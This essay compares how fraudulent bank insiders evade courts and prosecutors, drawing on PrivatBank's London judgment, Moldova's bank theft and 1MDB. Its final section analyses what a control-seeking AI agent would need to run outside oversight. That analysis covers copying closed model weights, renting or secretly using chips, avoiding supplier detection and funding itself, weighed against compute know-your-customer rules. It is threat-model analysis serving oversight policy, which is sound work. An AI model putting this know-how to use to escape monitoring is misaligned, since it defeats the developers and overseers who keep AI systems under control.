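In December 2016 Ukraine's central bank declared PrivatBank insolvent, and the state nationalised it. Shakhova (2026), in *PrivatBank secures major victory in $3 billion battle against former oligarch owners*, puts the shortfall in the bank's accounts at $5.5 billion. The state provided 155 billion hryvnias to cover it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *PrivatBank wins nearly $2 billion in London court in Kolomoisky fraud case*. Nationalisation also gave the bank managers willing to sue its two former owners, who until then had controlled the bank and any claim it had against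 them.

### Lawsuits in Ukraine

In late 2014, while regulators were asking questions, 46 borrowers sued their suppliers in Ukrainian courts for the return of advance payments, which accounted for some of the missing money. The courts ruled for the borrowers, but nobody enforced the rulings, according to Euromaidan Press' *PrivatBank finally beat its own billionaires*. The English trial judge later found that the parties had obtained the rulings by collusion. The same men controlled both sides, and the lawsuits made it look as though the borrowers were trying to recover their money. This does not require a corrupt judge, because an honest one may see no reason to refuse a ruling that both claimant and defendant want.

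The former owners also challenged the nationalisation. In April 2019 a Kyiv administrative court ruled it unlawful, which meant they might get the bank back. Ukraine's parliament responded in May 2020 with a law that stopped courts from returning nationalised banks to their former owners but allowed compensation.

Euromaidan Press, citing *Forbes Ukraine*, reports that PrivatBank sued Kolomoisky abroad, arguing that his power and influence in Ukraine prevented it from suing him effectively there. No English court ruled that Ukrainian judges were corrupt.

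Rulings from home courts can also protect defendants abroad. PrivatBank had brought a separate claim in Delaware, and in June 2025 a court there held that Ukrainian judgments could bind the bank in that case. ZN.UA's *How Kolomoiskyi and Boholiubov Lost in the High Court of London* says this made the bank's success in Delaware doubtful, because the bank had already lost one of the two relevant Ukrainian cases and was likely to lose the other.

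### The freezing order

A worldwide freezing order forbids defendants to sell, hide or give away their assets, up to a stated value, while a case is pending. Courts usually hear the first application without telling the defendants, who might otherwise move their assets before the hearing. A defendant who disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt of court. On 19 December 2017, after a full day's hearing, the High Court in London made such an order against Kolomoisky, Bogolyubov and the six companies that had received the money. It froze their assets up to a limit of $2.6 billion.

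Such an order still lets defendants pay their living expenses and lawyers. The Court of Appeal allowed Bogolyubov £151,600 a month to live on, and the trial judge cut this to £30,000 in 2025.

A claimant who goes to court without telling the other side must disclose the weaknesses in its case. In November 2018 another High Court judge, Timothy Fancourt, found that PrivatBank had deliberately failed to do so. 3VB's *PJSC Commercial Bank Privatbank v Kolomoisky*, a barristers' summary of the decision, explains that the bank had not properly told the court that the borrowers had repaid a substantial part of the loans. Fancourt discharged the freezing order, subject to an appeal, and held that the English courts had no jurisdiction over the claim.

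### Three English companies

The argument over jurisdiction concerned the Lugano Convention, a treaty that generally requires claimants to sue in the defendant's country of domicile. Both men lived in Switzerland, but the treaty also lets a claimant sue several defendants together in the home country of one of them if the claims are closely connected. Three of the companies that had received the money were English, so the bank sued them in London as "anchor defendants" and added the two men to the claim.

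Fancourt held that the bank had sued the English companies solely to bring the two men before an English court, which he considered an abuse of the rule. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in October 2019. Two of its three judges held that a claimant's purpose does not matter if the claims are closely connected. The third, Guy Newey, disagreed on that point, but all three rejected Fancourt's finding about the bank's purpose. The freezing order remained in force. In April 2020 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to a later update to GAVC Law's *PrivatBank v Kolomoisky and Boholiubov* (2019). By then, more than two years after the bank filed its claim, the courts had not yet decided whether there had been a fraud.

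The bank was able to bring its former owners to court in England partly because the companies that had helped move its money out were registered there. A shell company can thus expose its owner to the courts of the country where it is registered. This route has been harder to use since the United Kingdom left the Lugano arrangements at the end of 2020, because English courts now apply their own rules to such cases and have more freedom to send them elsewhere.

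The defendants also tried to use other lawsuits to block the English case. The trial judge found that Kolomoisky and the English companies had started defamation proceedings so that they could argue that another court was already dealing with the dispute.

### The fraud judgment

After postponements because of the war in Ukraine, the trial ran from June to November 2023. Neither man gave evidence. Interfax-Ukraine's *PrivatBank announces undisputed victory in London trial against Kolomoisky and Boholiubov* (2025) reports that both denied the allegations and argued that the bank had not identified any act of theirs that broke Ukrainian law.

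On 30 July 2025 the trial judge, William Trower, found both men liable for the entire $1.9 billion, less the real value of assets they had transferred to the bank. He held that the scheme was dishonest and the supply contracts were shams. He called the fraud one of the largest to come before the English courts, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary of *JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank v Bogolyubov and others* (2026).

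The main defence was that later payments had cleared almost all the loans in the claim. Suppose an insider takes $100 through one sham loan, then another $100 through a second, and uses the second $100 to repay the first loan. The first loan is now repaid on the books, but the bank is still missing $100. The defendants argued in effect that the bank had suffered no loss on the first loan and should have sued over the second. Trower rejected this because, under Ukrainian law, repaying the bank with its own misappropriated money did not remove its loss. He also found that the defendants had changed their argument at the end of the trial and that the evidence did not support the new version.

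Trower decided the claim against the two men under Ukraine's Civil Code, after hearing experts in Ukrainian law. PrivatBank won by taking a claim under Ukrainian law to a court it trusted. It did not need English law to be stricter, as a minority shareholder might in a case like SAICO's. Whether a Ukrainian court would have reached the same result is unknown.

The findings against the two men are civil, and a civil court has only to find that fraud was more likely than not. Kolomoisky has been in prison in Ukraine since September 2023, awaiting trial on separate charges. Those charges are unproven, and a conviction would require a higher standard of proof.

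### How a $1.9 billion claim became a $3 billion judgment

In November 2025 Trower fixed the amounts in a second ruling, *JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank v Igor Valeryevich Kolomoisky & Ors* (Trower, 2025). After a deduction of about $150 million for the transferred assets, the two men owed $1.762 billion, plus $1.190 billion in interest up to July 2025 and £76.4 million towards the bank's legal costs. The total was slightly more than $3 billion.

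Interest made up two-fifths of the debt, not counting legal costs. Without it, the defendants would have had free use of the money for more than ten years. Trower awarded compound interest because a bank would have reinvested its earnings. Simple interest at the same rates would have been $914 million, or $276 million less.

The legal costs were also unusually large. PrivatBank put its costs at £110.5 million, excluding some items. Kolomoisky's were about £110 million and Bogolyubov's up to £27.3 million. A state-owned bank with billions at stake could afford this, but the small investors in the furniture company, who lost €4.2 million on the warehouse, could not justify spending anywhere near as much. Foreign litigation on this scale is therefore mainly a remedy for rich claimants with large losses.

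The defendants asked Trower to suspend enforcement while they sought permission to appeal, and he refused. They then missed the deadline to pay. The Court of Appeal dismissed their appeals on 22 May 2026. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 October, almost nine years after the bank filed its claim and more than twelve years after the money left.

### Collecting the money

PrivatBank had a final judgment but still had to find assets and persuade courts in the relevant countries to let it seize them. The freezing order only restrained the defendants and gave PrivatBank no priority over their other creditors. Bogolyubov said he owed another businessman, Victor Pinchuk, more than $100 million, and his former wife was seeking large sums in their divorce case. Trower also thought it possible that fictitious creditors would come forward to obstruct the bank.

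Trower also could not assume that the order had kept the assets safe. By his November ruling, the two men had successfully opposed the order's recognition in Cyprus and Switzerland, both important places for enforcement. He saw evidence that they had breached the order, although he had not made findings to the criminal standard that contempt of court requires. ZN.UA reports that Bogolyubov liquidated about 30 companies in the British Virgin Islands in 2023. Trower concluded that Bogolyubov's conduct over some of these dissolutions gave the bank grounds to believe he was trying to make enforcement harder.

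Dissolving a company did not always protect it from liability. One of the six companies that had received the bank's money had been dissolved before the judgment. Trower still entered judgment against that company because the British Virgin Islands had amended its law in 2022 to let creditors pursue dissolved companies for old debts.

According to ZN.UA, Kolomoisky asked the court in December 2024 to relax the freezing order so he could urgently sell seven grounded aircraft for $40 million. A valuation from the previous year had put them at $113.6 million, and the proposed seller had never sold aircraft before. Because of the order, he had to ask first, which gave the bank and the judge a chance to examine the price.

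Bogolyubov's assets were spread across 306 foreign companies, which needed registered offices, directors and nominee shareholders to stay in existence. Trower reluctantly let him set aside up to £12 million for these and other costs of complying with the court's orders. Trower thought the sum looked extravagant, but feared that the companies' assets would become even harder to trace if the service providers went unpaid. A court can thus have reason to let a debtor spend money maintaining the same structure that makes his assets difficult to find.

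Trower had protected certain funds in accounts held by Bogolyubov's English solicitors so that Bogolyubov could pay for his appeal. Solicitors Journal's *Privatbank v Kolomoisky* reports that this protection ended as soon as the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. The bank could then enforce against the accounts, even though more than £950,000 in earlier legal bills remained unpaid.

For the rest, Shakhova cites a person close to the case who said the bank would focus on the frozen assets. This person said the assets' location and content were well known, but recovering them would be difficult and take a long time.

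## Protection from prosecution

PrivatBank's new managers could sue its former owners without asking a prosecutor. A criminal case usually depends on state officials, whom an insider may be able to befriend, pay or frighten. Unlike a civil judgment for damages, a conviction can also put the insider in prison.

### From the first complaint to the pardon

Suppose the furniture company's small investors report the warehouse sale to the police. A police chief can shelve the complaint or give it to an officer who has never read a balance sheet. If investigators find evidence anyway, a minister may transfer them to other work. A prosecutor can call the evidence too weak, or charge the owner with a minor bookkeeping offence instead of fraud. Outsiders find such decisions hard to challenge because honest officials also reject many complaints for lack of evidence or staff.

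A long enough delay can protect the owner as well as a refusal to prosecute, because many countries set a limitation period after which prosecutors can no longer charge an offence. If the owner wins a seat in parliament, the police may need the chamber's consent to arrest him. If a court convicts him, a head of state may be able to shorten his sentence or pardon him.

An owner who flees needs the help of officials in another country. Extradition is the formal surrender of a person to a state that wants to try or punish them. A court typically checks whether the request meets the legal conditions, and a minister then decides. The conduct must normally be a crime in both countries, and many treaties allow a state to refuse if the charges are political. Some states, including Russia and China, do not extradite their own citizens, so citizenship there may protect a fugitive better than a residence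 permit.

Asylum is harder to obtain honestly. The 1951 Refugee Convention excludes people who have probably committed a serious non-political crime before arriving. A banker fleeing fraud charges therefore has to argue that the charges are a pretext for persecution. This is sometimes true, so a grant of asylum does not by itself show that anyone paid for it.

### A bargain that no court will enforce

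In return, officials may get money, a stake in a business, campaign funds or jobs for relatives. An insider who owns a television station can offer friendly coverage, and one who controls members of parliament can offer votes.

No court will enforce a prosecutor's promise made in exchange for a bribe. If the owner pays in advance for ten years of protection, the prosecutor can ask for more a year later. If payment is due only after the limitation period ends, the owner will have no reason to pay by then. The two will therefore tend to trade in instalments, and each will continue only as long as the other still has something to offer.

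Each also knows enough to send the other to prison, which gives both a reason to stay loyal. But if the police arrest one of them, that person may offer to testify against the other in exchange for leniency.

Even a loyal patron can lose office. If the chance of that is 10% a year, the patron has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of staying in office for ten years. The owner could hedge by paying rival parties as well, but that would cost more. Finding a new patron after the old one has fallen is likely to cost more still, since everyone can see how badly the owner needs one.

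### What political connections are worth

Maria Correia's *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (2014) comes closest to measuring protection directly. Correia used campaign contributions and lobbying to measure US companies' long-standing political ties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, brought fewer enforcement actions against connected companies, and those it did pursue paid lower penalties. The effect was stronger when contributions went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC, and when companies paid lobbyists who had once worked there.

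One would expect this pattern if companies were buying leniency, but it does not prove that they were. An enforcement action requires both misconduct and a decision to pursue it, and researchers cannot see misconduct that nobody pursued. Connected companies might have broken fewer rules or hired better lawyers. SEC actions are also civil, so the findings provide little evidence about the risk of prison.

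*Political Connections and Minority-Shareholder Protection* (Henk Berkman, Rebel Cole and Lawrence Fu, 2010) examines how share prices in China responded to the announcement of three new rules meant to protect small shareholders. Companies that did a lot of business with their own insiders gained more than others, presumably because their shareholders had more to gain from a crackdown. Companies with strong ties to the government did not benefit. Berkman and his colleagues infer that investors did not expect regulators to enforce the rules against well-connected controlling shareholders. Those investors may have been wrong, and companies close to the government differ from others in many ways, but the result suggests that a better law can leave political protection intact.

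Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) provides the strongest evidence of causation. Fisman studied 79 companies listed in Jakarta, which a local consultancy had rated from 1 to 5 for dependence on Indonesia's President Suharto. The market reacted to rumours about Suharto's health six times between 1995 and 1997. The rumours had nothing to do with how well any company was run, so if dependent companies lost more value than others, the likely reason was that investors feared those companies would lose their patron.

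Fisman measured how alarming each rumour was by how far the Jakarta market fell, after adjusting for movements elsewhere in the region. For each 1% the market fell, a company's share price fell about 0.28 percentage points more for every step up the dependence scale. Investment bankers told Fisman that the market might drop by 20% if Suharto died suddenly. The share prices of the most dependent companies would then fall roughly 22 percentage points (4 × 0.28 × 20) more than those of the least dependent, which are four steps lower on the scale.

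The extrapolation is large, since the actual rumours moved the market much less than 20%. Suharto's friends also received licences, loans and monopolies, and we can't tell from share prices how much of the value came from these and how much from protection against prosecutors. The study does show that much of their companies' value depended on Suharto staying alive and in office.

### The Moldovan bank theft

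In November 2014, about $1 billion turned out to be missing from three Moldovan banks, Banca de Economii, Unibank and Banca Socială. That was roughly an eighth of the country's annual output. The banks had made large loans to connected companies, which passed the money through shell companies and foreign accounts. The state rescued the depositors and left taxpayers with the debt.

Ilan Shor, a businessman who had chaired the board of Banca de Economii, became a central suspect. In October 2015 the prosecutor general told parliament that Shor had admitted paying about $250 million in bribes to Vlad Filat, a former prime minister. Filat led a party in the governing coalition and had parliamentary immunity, but parliament lifted it the same day and officers led him out of the building. In 2016 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for corruption and influence peddling. Filat denied the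 charges and blamed Vladimir Plahotniuc, a rival within the coalition and one of the country's richest men. Filat's seat in the governing majority protected him only while his partners thought him worth defending, and they may have come to see an advantage in his imprisonment.

Shor stayed out of prison for a while. A court sentenced him to seven and a half years in 2017 but left him free during his long appeal. He remained mayor of the town of Orhei and won a seat in parliament in February 2019.

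By then Plahotniuc led the Democratic Party and was widely regarded as running the country, although he held no government post. The election left his party without a majority. In June 2019 rival pro-European and pro-Russian blocs agreed to govern together to remove him. The Democrats held out for about a week before handing over power. Plahotniuc left the country, and so did Shor. In 2023 an appeal court raised Shor's sentence to 15 years in his absence and ordered the confiscation of assets worth almost $300 million.

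Plahotniuc first went to the United States, which banned him from further entry in January 2020, and Moldovan officials later traced him to Turkey. Greek police arrested him at Athens airport in July 2025, and Greece extradited him that September. On 22 April 2026 a Chișinău court sentenced him to 19 years, six fewer than prosecutors had requested, according to Timpul.md's *Dosarul „Frauda bancară”* (2026). The court convicted him of bank fraud, participation in a criminal organisation and money laundering.

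The conviction is not final, because both sides appealed. Prosecutors still want a 25-year sentence, and Timpul.md reports that they are contesting the trial court's refusal to confiscate $39.2 million and €3.5 million. At a hearing on 16 November, the defence asked for the case to restart from the beginning. Popa (2026), in *Apărarea lui Plahotniuc cere rejudecarea de la zero a dosarului „Frauda bancară”*, reports that the defence argues the panel of judges was unlawfully composed and evidence was lacking.

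Plahotniuc says the case is politically dictated. The timing fits both his account and the prosecutors', because a new government might remove an opponent's improper protection or might invent charges. The trial court rejected part of what the prosecution wanted, which is some evidence that it was not simply taking orders. The proceedings also extended beyond politicians. A court sentenced Grigore Gacikevici, a former head of Banca de Economii, to 13 years and four former members of the bank's credit committee to at least five years each, as Calmis reports in *Fostul șef al BEM, Grigore Gacikevici, condamnat la 13 ani de închisoare*.

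### 1MDB and the prime minister

Najib Razak co-founded the Malaysian state fund 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009, while prime minister. US investigators say that around $4.5 billion disappeared from it and that more than $1 billion reached accounts linked to Najib, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia court denies ex-PM Najib Razak’s request to suspend 15-year jail term* (2026). He denies wrongdoing and says others misled him about where the money came from.

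At first Najib needed no patron because he was the head of government. In July 2015, while a task force was examining payments into his accounts, he replaced the attorney-general and dismissed a deputy prime minister who had criticised his handling of the scandal. The new attorney-general announced in January 2016 that $681 million in Najib's accounts had been a gift from the Saudi royal family and that he would bring no charges. Investigators in the United States, Switzerland and Singapore continued their work because Najib could not replace their superiors.

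Najib's protection at home ended with the election of 9 May 2018, when the coalition led by his party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), lost power for the first time since independence. Within days the new government barred him from leaving the country, and police searched his homes. Prosecutors charged him in July.

Courts have since convicted Najib twice. In 2020 a court found him guilty over 42 million ringgit from SRC International, a former 1MDB subsidiary, and sentenced him to 12 years in prison. He stayed free until Malaysia's highest court upheld the verdict in August 2022. His party, UMNO, held the premiership again by then, but that did not protect him, and it makes the ruling hard to explain as revenge by the people who beat him in 2018. In December 2025 another court convicted him of abuse of power and money laundering in the main 1MDB case and sentenced him to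 15 years in prison and fines of $2.8 billion.

Two kings have since eased Najib's punishment. The previous king halved the SRC sentence in 2024 and cut the fine from 210 million ringgit to 50 million. In September 2026 the present king allowed Najib to serve the rest of his sentence at home once the fine was paid. Najib said he could not pay because his accounts were frozen. UMNO, now a partner in Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's government, raised the money from the public and paid the fine on 6 November.

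Even a royal order needed other officials to carry it out. *Najib pays $15.7 million fine, but his road home hits legal roadblock* (Mustafa, 2026) explains that the attorney-general's office halted the transfer the same day. Najib is supposed to begin the 15-year sentence after completing the SRC sentence, and the office wanted to know whether paying the fine had already completed it. If it had, he would have to start the longer sentence at once instead of going home. The palace publicly rebuked the office, and on 10 November the High Court cleared the transfer, as ABC News' *Malaysian high court clears final hurdle for former Prime Minister Najib's transfer* (2026) reports. Astro Awani's *Najib peroleh lanjutan masa 90 hari untuk fail petisyen rayuan kes 1MDB* confirms that he has been under house arrest since that day.

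Najib's house arrest is due to last until 23 August 2028, when he will be 75 and the longer sentence is due to start. He is appealing the 1MDB conviction. On 2 December he obtained another 90 days to file his petition because the record runs to 247 volumes and about 50,000 pages, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Najib granted 90-day extension to file petition of appeal in 1MDB case* (2026). The Malaysian Bar, the lawyers' professional body, wants to challenge the 2024 sentence reduction in court. The Court of Appeal will decide on 7 January whether the challenge can proceed, according to The Star's *Jan 7 set for decision on Malaysian Bar's appeal over Najib's sentence* (2026).

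Helping Najib has caused considerable political trouble. Anthony Loke, who leads the largest party in the governing coalition, offered to resign as transport minister over the pardon, effective when Najib started his house arrest. A patron who helps a convicted man uses up support that could have gone to something else, and a weaker or more cautious patron might decide not to help.

### The fugitive financier

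US and Malaysian prosecutors accuse the financier Low Taek Jho, known as Jho Low, of planning the theft from 1MDB. No court has convicted him, and he denies wrongdoing. Two former Goldman Sachs bankers were convicted in the United States, Tim Leissner by guilty plea and Roger Ng by a jury.

Low held no important public office. His influence in Malaysia depended on his closeness to Najib and those around him, and it ended when they lost power. He left the country before the 2018 election and has avoided arrest since. Malaysian officials have said they believed he was in China or Macau, while Beijing has denied sheltering him. Cyprus granted him citizenship through its investor programme in 2015, but its government moved to revoke it in 2019, which shows that bought citizenship can also depend on a later government's willingness to honour the sale.

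Low also appears to have tried to buy protection in the United States. A jury convicted the musician Pras Michel of conspiring with Low and a Chinese official in a lobbying campaign to stop the US investigations. The campaign failed, and the money spent on it became evidence in a new criminal case. Low has not stood trial over the campaign.

In 2024 Low settled a US civil case in which the Justice Department sought $100 million in assets. He has also asked President Donald Trump for a pardon. Malaysiakini's *No Trump pardon for Jho Low as US Independence Day fete ends* (2026) reports that he was not among the 11 people pardoned for Independence Day and that his request was still pending.

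An American pardon would protect Low only from federal prosecution. Anwar has promised to pursue him whatever the US government decides, according to South China Morning Post's *Anwar vows Malaysia to pursue Jho Low over 1MDB* (2026). Singapore's warrants also remain in force, and its authorities still hold about $78 million in assets tied to Low and his family, according to South China Morning Post's *Singapore says Jho Low arrest warrants still in force* (2026).

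### Fugitives who are never caught

Low has been free for more than eight years, and some fugitives die without ever appearing in court. Shor also remained out of reach after he fled, first to Israel, where he is a citizen, and later to Moscow. The fallen patrons of Moldova and Malaysia are arguably a biased sample, because when protection works, there is no trial to write about.

A willing state can refuse to extradite a fugitive, issue them a passport, let them do business, and keep foreign agents and creditors away. Its police only have to ignore any red notice, which is a request circulated through Interpol, the international police organisation, to find and provisionally arrest someone. Each country decides for itself whether to act on a red notice.

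But this protection works only inside the country that grants it. Greek police detained Plahotniuc after six years of freedom, reportedly as he was about to board a flight to Dubai. A fugitive who stays put still has difficulty banking. The United States sanctioned both Plahotniuc and Shor in 2022, and banks that need access to dollars avoid people on its sanctions list, even in countries that would never arrest them. The EU sanctioned both men in 2023. Its courts annulled Plahotniuc's original listing, but he remains under sanctions on an updated list, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026).

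A fugitive also has to remain useful to the state that protects him. Moldovan authorities accuse Shor of working from Moscow with Russian money to buy votes and organise protests against Moldova's pro-European government. If they are right, he is politically useful to Russia, and he could lose its protection if he stopped this work or if Moscow made peace with Chișinău.

The American financier Robert Vesco shows how such a dependence can end. The SEC accused him in 1972 of looting $224 million from a group of investment funds. He fled to Costa Rica, where he put money into a company linked to President José Figueres, and in 1974 the country changed its extradition law in a way that helped him. In 1978 Costa Rica elected a president who had promised to expel him, and Vesco moved through several countries before settling in Cuba in 1982. Cuba never handed him over to the United States, but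 in 1996 a Cuban court sentenced him to 13 years over a business venture on the island. He spent much of his last decade in prison and reportedly died in Havana in 2007.

US prosecutors charged the commodity trader Marc Rich in 1983 with tax evasion and illegal trading with Iran, but he lived comfortably in Switzerland until his death in 2013. He received a presidential pardon in 2001. Switzerland had refused to extradite him because its law did not treat the alleged offences as grounds for extradition. He was therefore protected by a general rule and did not depend on the favour of whoever was in office. Few expropriators can rely on such a rule, because fraud and theft are crimes almost everywhere. They usually need officials to make an exception for them, which later officials can revoke.

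## Compute: what an AI agent must keep running on

An AI agent uses compute with every step it takes, whereas a fugitive financier can live for years on the money from one scheme.

A language model writes in tokens, each roughly a short word. To produce one token, the chips combine numbers representing the text so far with the model's weights. They then add the token to the text and start again. An agent that reads a web page, writes a program and corrects its mistakes may repeat this loop many thousands of times. The weights have to sit in fast memory next to the chips, and that memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

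Nobody can save up computing time the way the warehouse owner can save money, because an hour that a chip spends idle is lost. Even if the agent owned its chips, somebody would still have to house and power them and replace the ones that fail.

### Running a model or calling one

Most agents combine a model with an ordinary program, often called a scaffold. The scaffold sends instructions to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and stores the model's notes. It can run on a cheap rented server. The model needs expensive chips, but the agent does not have to control them itself.

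Many agents call a model that a company hosts. The scaffold sends text over the internet, the company runs the model on its own machines, and the customer pays by the token. Such an agent needs an account with the company, but not the weights or specialised chips. The company can examine the agent's requests and close the account at any time. If an agent moved its scaffold to a foreign server but kept calling its developer's model, the developer could still monitor its requests and cut off its access.

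An agent needs a copy of the weights to run its model without a host. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. The developer of a closed model keeps them secret, so an agent built on one would first have to copy them out of the company. If an agent ran its own copy, no host could read its requests or apply misuse filters, but the agent would have to find enough chips to hold the whole model.

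### The rent for a trillion parameters

A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone require thirteen chips. Suppliers usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so the agent needs two servers. Together they have 1,280 GB of memory, which leaves 280 GB for the text the agent is working on.

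Rental prices vary a good deal between suppliers and over time. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, with 730 hours in an average month, the bill is

16 × $3 × 730 = $35,040.

Each $1 increase in the hourly price adds $11,680 to the monthly bill. The table shows how the bill changes with the size of the model and the precision of its weights.

| Model | H100 chips | Monthly rent at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
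| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each, bare minimum | 13 | $28,470 |
| The same model on two full servers | 16 | $35,040 |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each, one server | 8 | $17,520 |
| 30 billion parameters, one byte each | 1 | $2,190 |

Storing each parameter in half a byte saves money but somewhat reduces quality. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which speeds them up but doesn't shrink the file. An agent that could tolerate generating only a few words per second might keep the weights in ordinary server memory and do without most of the AI chips. A supplier watching only for large orders of AI chips would then miss it.

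If a euro is worth about a dollar, the €4.2 million the warehouse owner gained would pay for the two servers for ten years. But the supplier could end the arrangement in any month.

### Whether an agent can pay its own way

The requirement that a self-supporting agent earn at least what it spends is a break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

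R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected value. The costs on the right are, in order, inference (running or calling the model), outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. For an agent that runs its own trillion-parameter model, the $35,040 is mostly C_inf.

An agent that meets this condition on average, by breaking even over a year, can still miss a payment in a bad month and lose its servers, so it also needs reserves.

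Failures affect both sides of the inequality. Suppose the agent takes freelance jobs that pay $200 each, but only if the work is acceptable. If it succeeds half the time, it earns $100 per attempt on average and needs about 350 attempts a month to cover the rent. At a 2.5% success rate, it earns $5 per attempt and needs about 7,000. The freelance site would probably close its account well before it made that many attempts.

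The 2.5% comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that gave agents real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architecture. Qu and colleagues cited it in April 2026 as evidence that agents could not yet support themselves. But the result dates from 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Agents at Anthropic, for example, already do the kind of research and engineering that companies pay people well to do.

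However, an agent that can do valuable work may still not make a profit. A client who wants a job done by AI can usually call a hosted model directly, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards their costs. A self-supporting agent would have to undercut the hosts, find clients who don't know how cheap the work has become, or do work the hosts refuse, such as fraud.

Running costs also vary widely. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would make roughly $870 a month, a fortieth of the rent on sixteen chips. But they also note that MiniMax M2.5, a cheaper model, reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. The blog income would just cover that $730 a month, not counting tools and fees. One good week is little evidence that the income would last, and it might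 stop once the site or its advertisers noticed they were paying for an AI agent's posts.

Part of the gap arises because a host can spread the cost of its hardware over many customers. When a chip reads a weight from memory, it can apply that weight to many texts at once. An agent with its own sixteen chips could spread the cost in the same way by running copies of itself. With fifty copies working in parallel, each would have to earn only about $700 a month, but the agent would need paying work for all fifty.

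Qu and colleagues found no benchmark that measures both what an agent earns and what it spends. They found little evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods, partly because small early errors build up over a long job. Whether the agents of late 2026 could do so is unsettled. A control-seeking agent might not need to break even, since a single theft or a human supporter could fund months of compute.

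### Who rents out chips

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that the same three companies run about 60% of the world's AI data centres. For comparison, the three largest US commercial banks hold 35% of their industry's assets.

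A customer cut off by those three companies would still have the remaining third of the market, which was worth about $47 billion that quarter. That third includes firms that specialise in renting out AI chips and some that resell capacity from other people's machines. An agent spending $35,040 a month would account for less than a millionth of the whole market, and even a small supplier could serve it without building anything new.

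The market is also changing quickly. It reached $168 billion in the third quarter, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Over a year, Google's share rose three percentage points and Amazon's fell three. Anthropic and SpaceX joined the ten largest suppliers for the first time. Anthropic's arrival means an AI developer may now also be renting out infrastructure to others.

A university, a cryptocurrency miner or an enthusiast with a few graphics cards can run an open model on their own hardware, without using a cloud company or telling anyone. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at full load. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chips alone costs about $1,200 a month, a small fraction of the price of renting them. But buying them costs several hundred thousand dollars, and a person has to plug them in. To use such hardware, an agent would need a willing owner,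 or one who had not noticed that somebody else was using it.

The companies that host models are suppliers too. Some accept cryptocurrency, which makes it easier for an agent without a bank account to pay them. A host that runs a model on rented chips depends on a cloud company. If the cloud company closed the host's account, it would cut off all the agents that use the host, along with the host's legitimate customers.

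### Customer checks for compute

Banks have to establish who their customers are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that supply large amounts of compute. They wanted to find out who was developing the most capable AI models and to stop Chinese customers from renting chips they could not legally buy.

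Egan and Heim define the scheme's threshold as a total number of computing operations. Suppliers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations. The government would revise the threshold regularly, since better training methods allow developers to build a capable model with fewer operations. When a customer exceeded the threshold, the supplier would have to gather information about the customer, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report customers who matched a government profile of high-risk users, and the government could tell it to refuse service. Suppliers would also need to cooperate, because a customer could otherwise split its computing among them and stay below the threshold at each.

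Renting out compute gives the authorities more control than selling chips. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot take it back or dictate its use. A cloud company can see how much compute a customer is using and cut off access at any moment. This control is one reason Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to US clouds. They also thought a ban would push Chinese developers towards their own chips and suppliers.

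*Governing Through the Cloud*, a later study of the same idea, assigns compute suppliers four roles. As securers, they protect AI systems and infrastructure, which includes preventing theft of the weights stored on their machines. As record keepers, they tell officials who is using large amounts of compute. As verifiers, they check whether customers' activity matches what they have declared. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

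A supplier might be able to verify a lot about a computing job without reading the customer's data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, suppliers already have most of the information needed to tell how much compute a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, whereas the load from inference tends to rise and fall with demand. This difference helps officials check whether a customer who declared inference is secretly training a large model. It helps much less in identifying an AI agent, because an agent's inference looks much like an ordinary chatbot's.

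The roles of record keeper and enforcer probably matter most for such an agent. Records could link a suspicious server to an account, a payment and other servers rented in the same name. The supplier could then shut down all the servers at once. But it would first need a reason to look, such as a complaint from a company the agent had hacked.

### US and EU law in late 2026

The United States has proposed identity checks for cloud customers but has not required them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The proposal rested on two executive orders, signed by President Trump in 2021 and President Biden in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in the AGORA database of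 AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, still described cloud companies as having no binding obligation to verify their customers.

In an example from the same article, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

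Industry groups resisted the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the department that identity checks were costly, placed a heavy burden on small businesses and did little to reduce abuse of cloud services. It preferred cybersecurity practices that detect abuse directly. The Chamber represents companies that would have had to pay for the checks, but its argument that they do little to reduce abuse has some merit. In the shell company experiments, many providers ignored identity rules, and a criminal with a stolen passport can pass a simple check.

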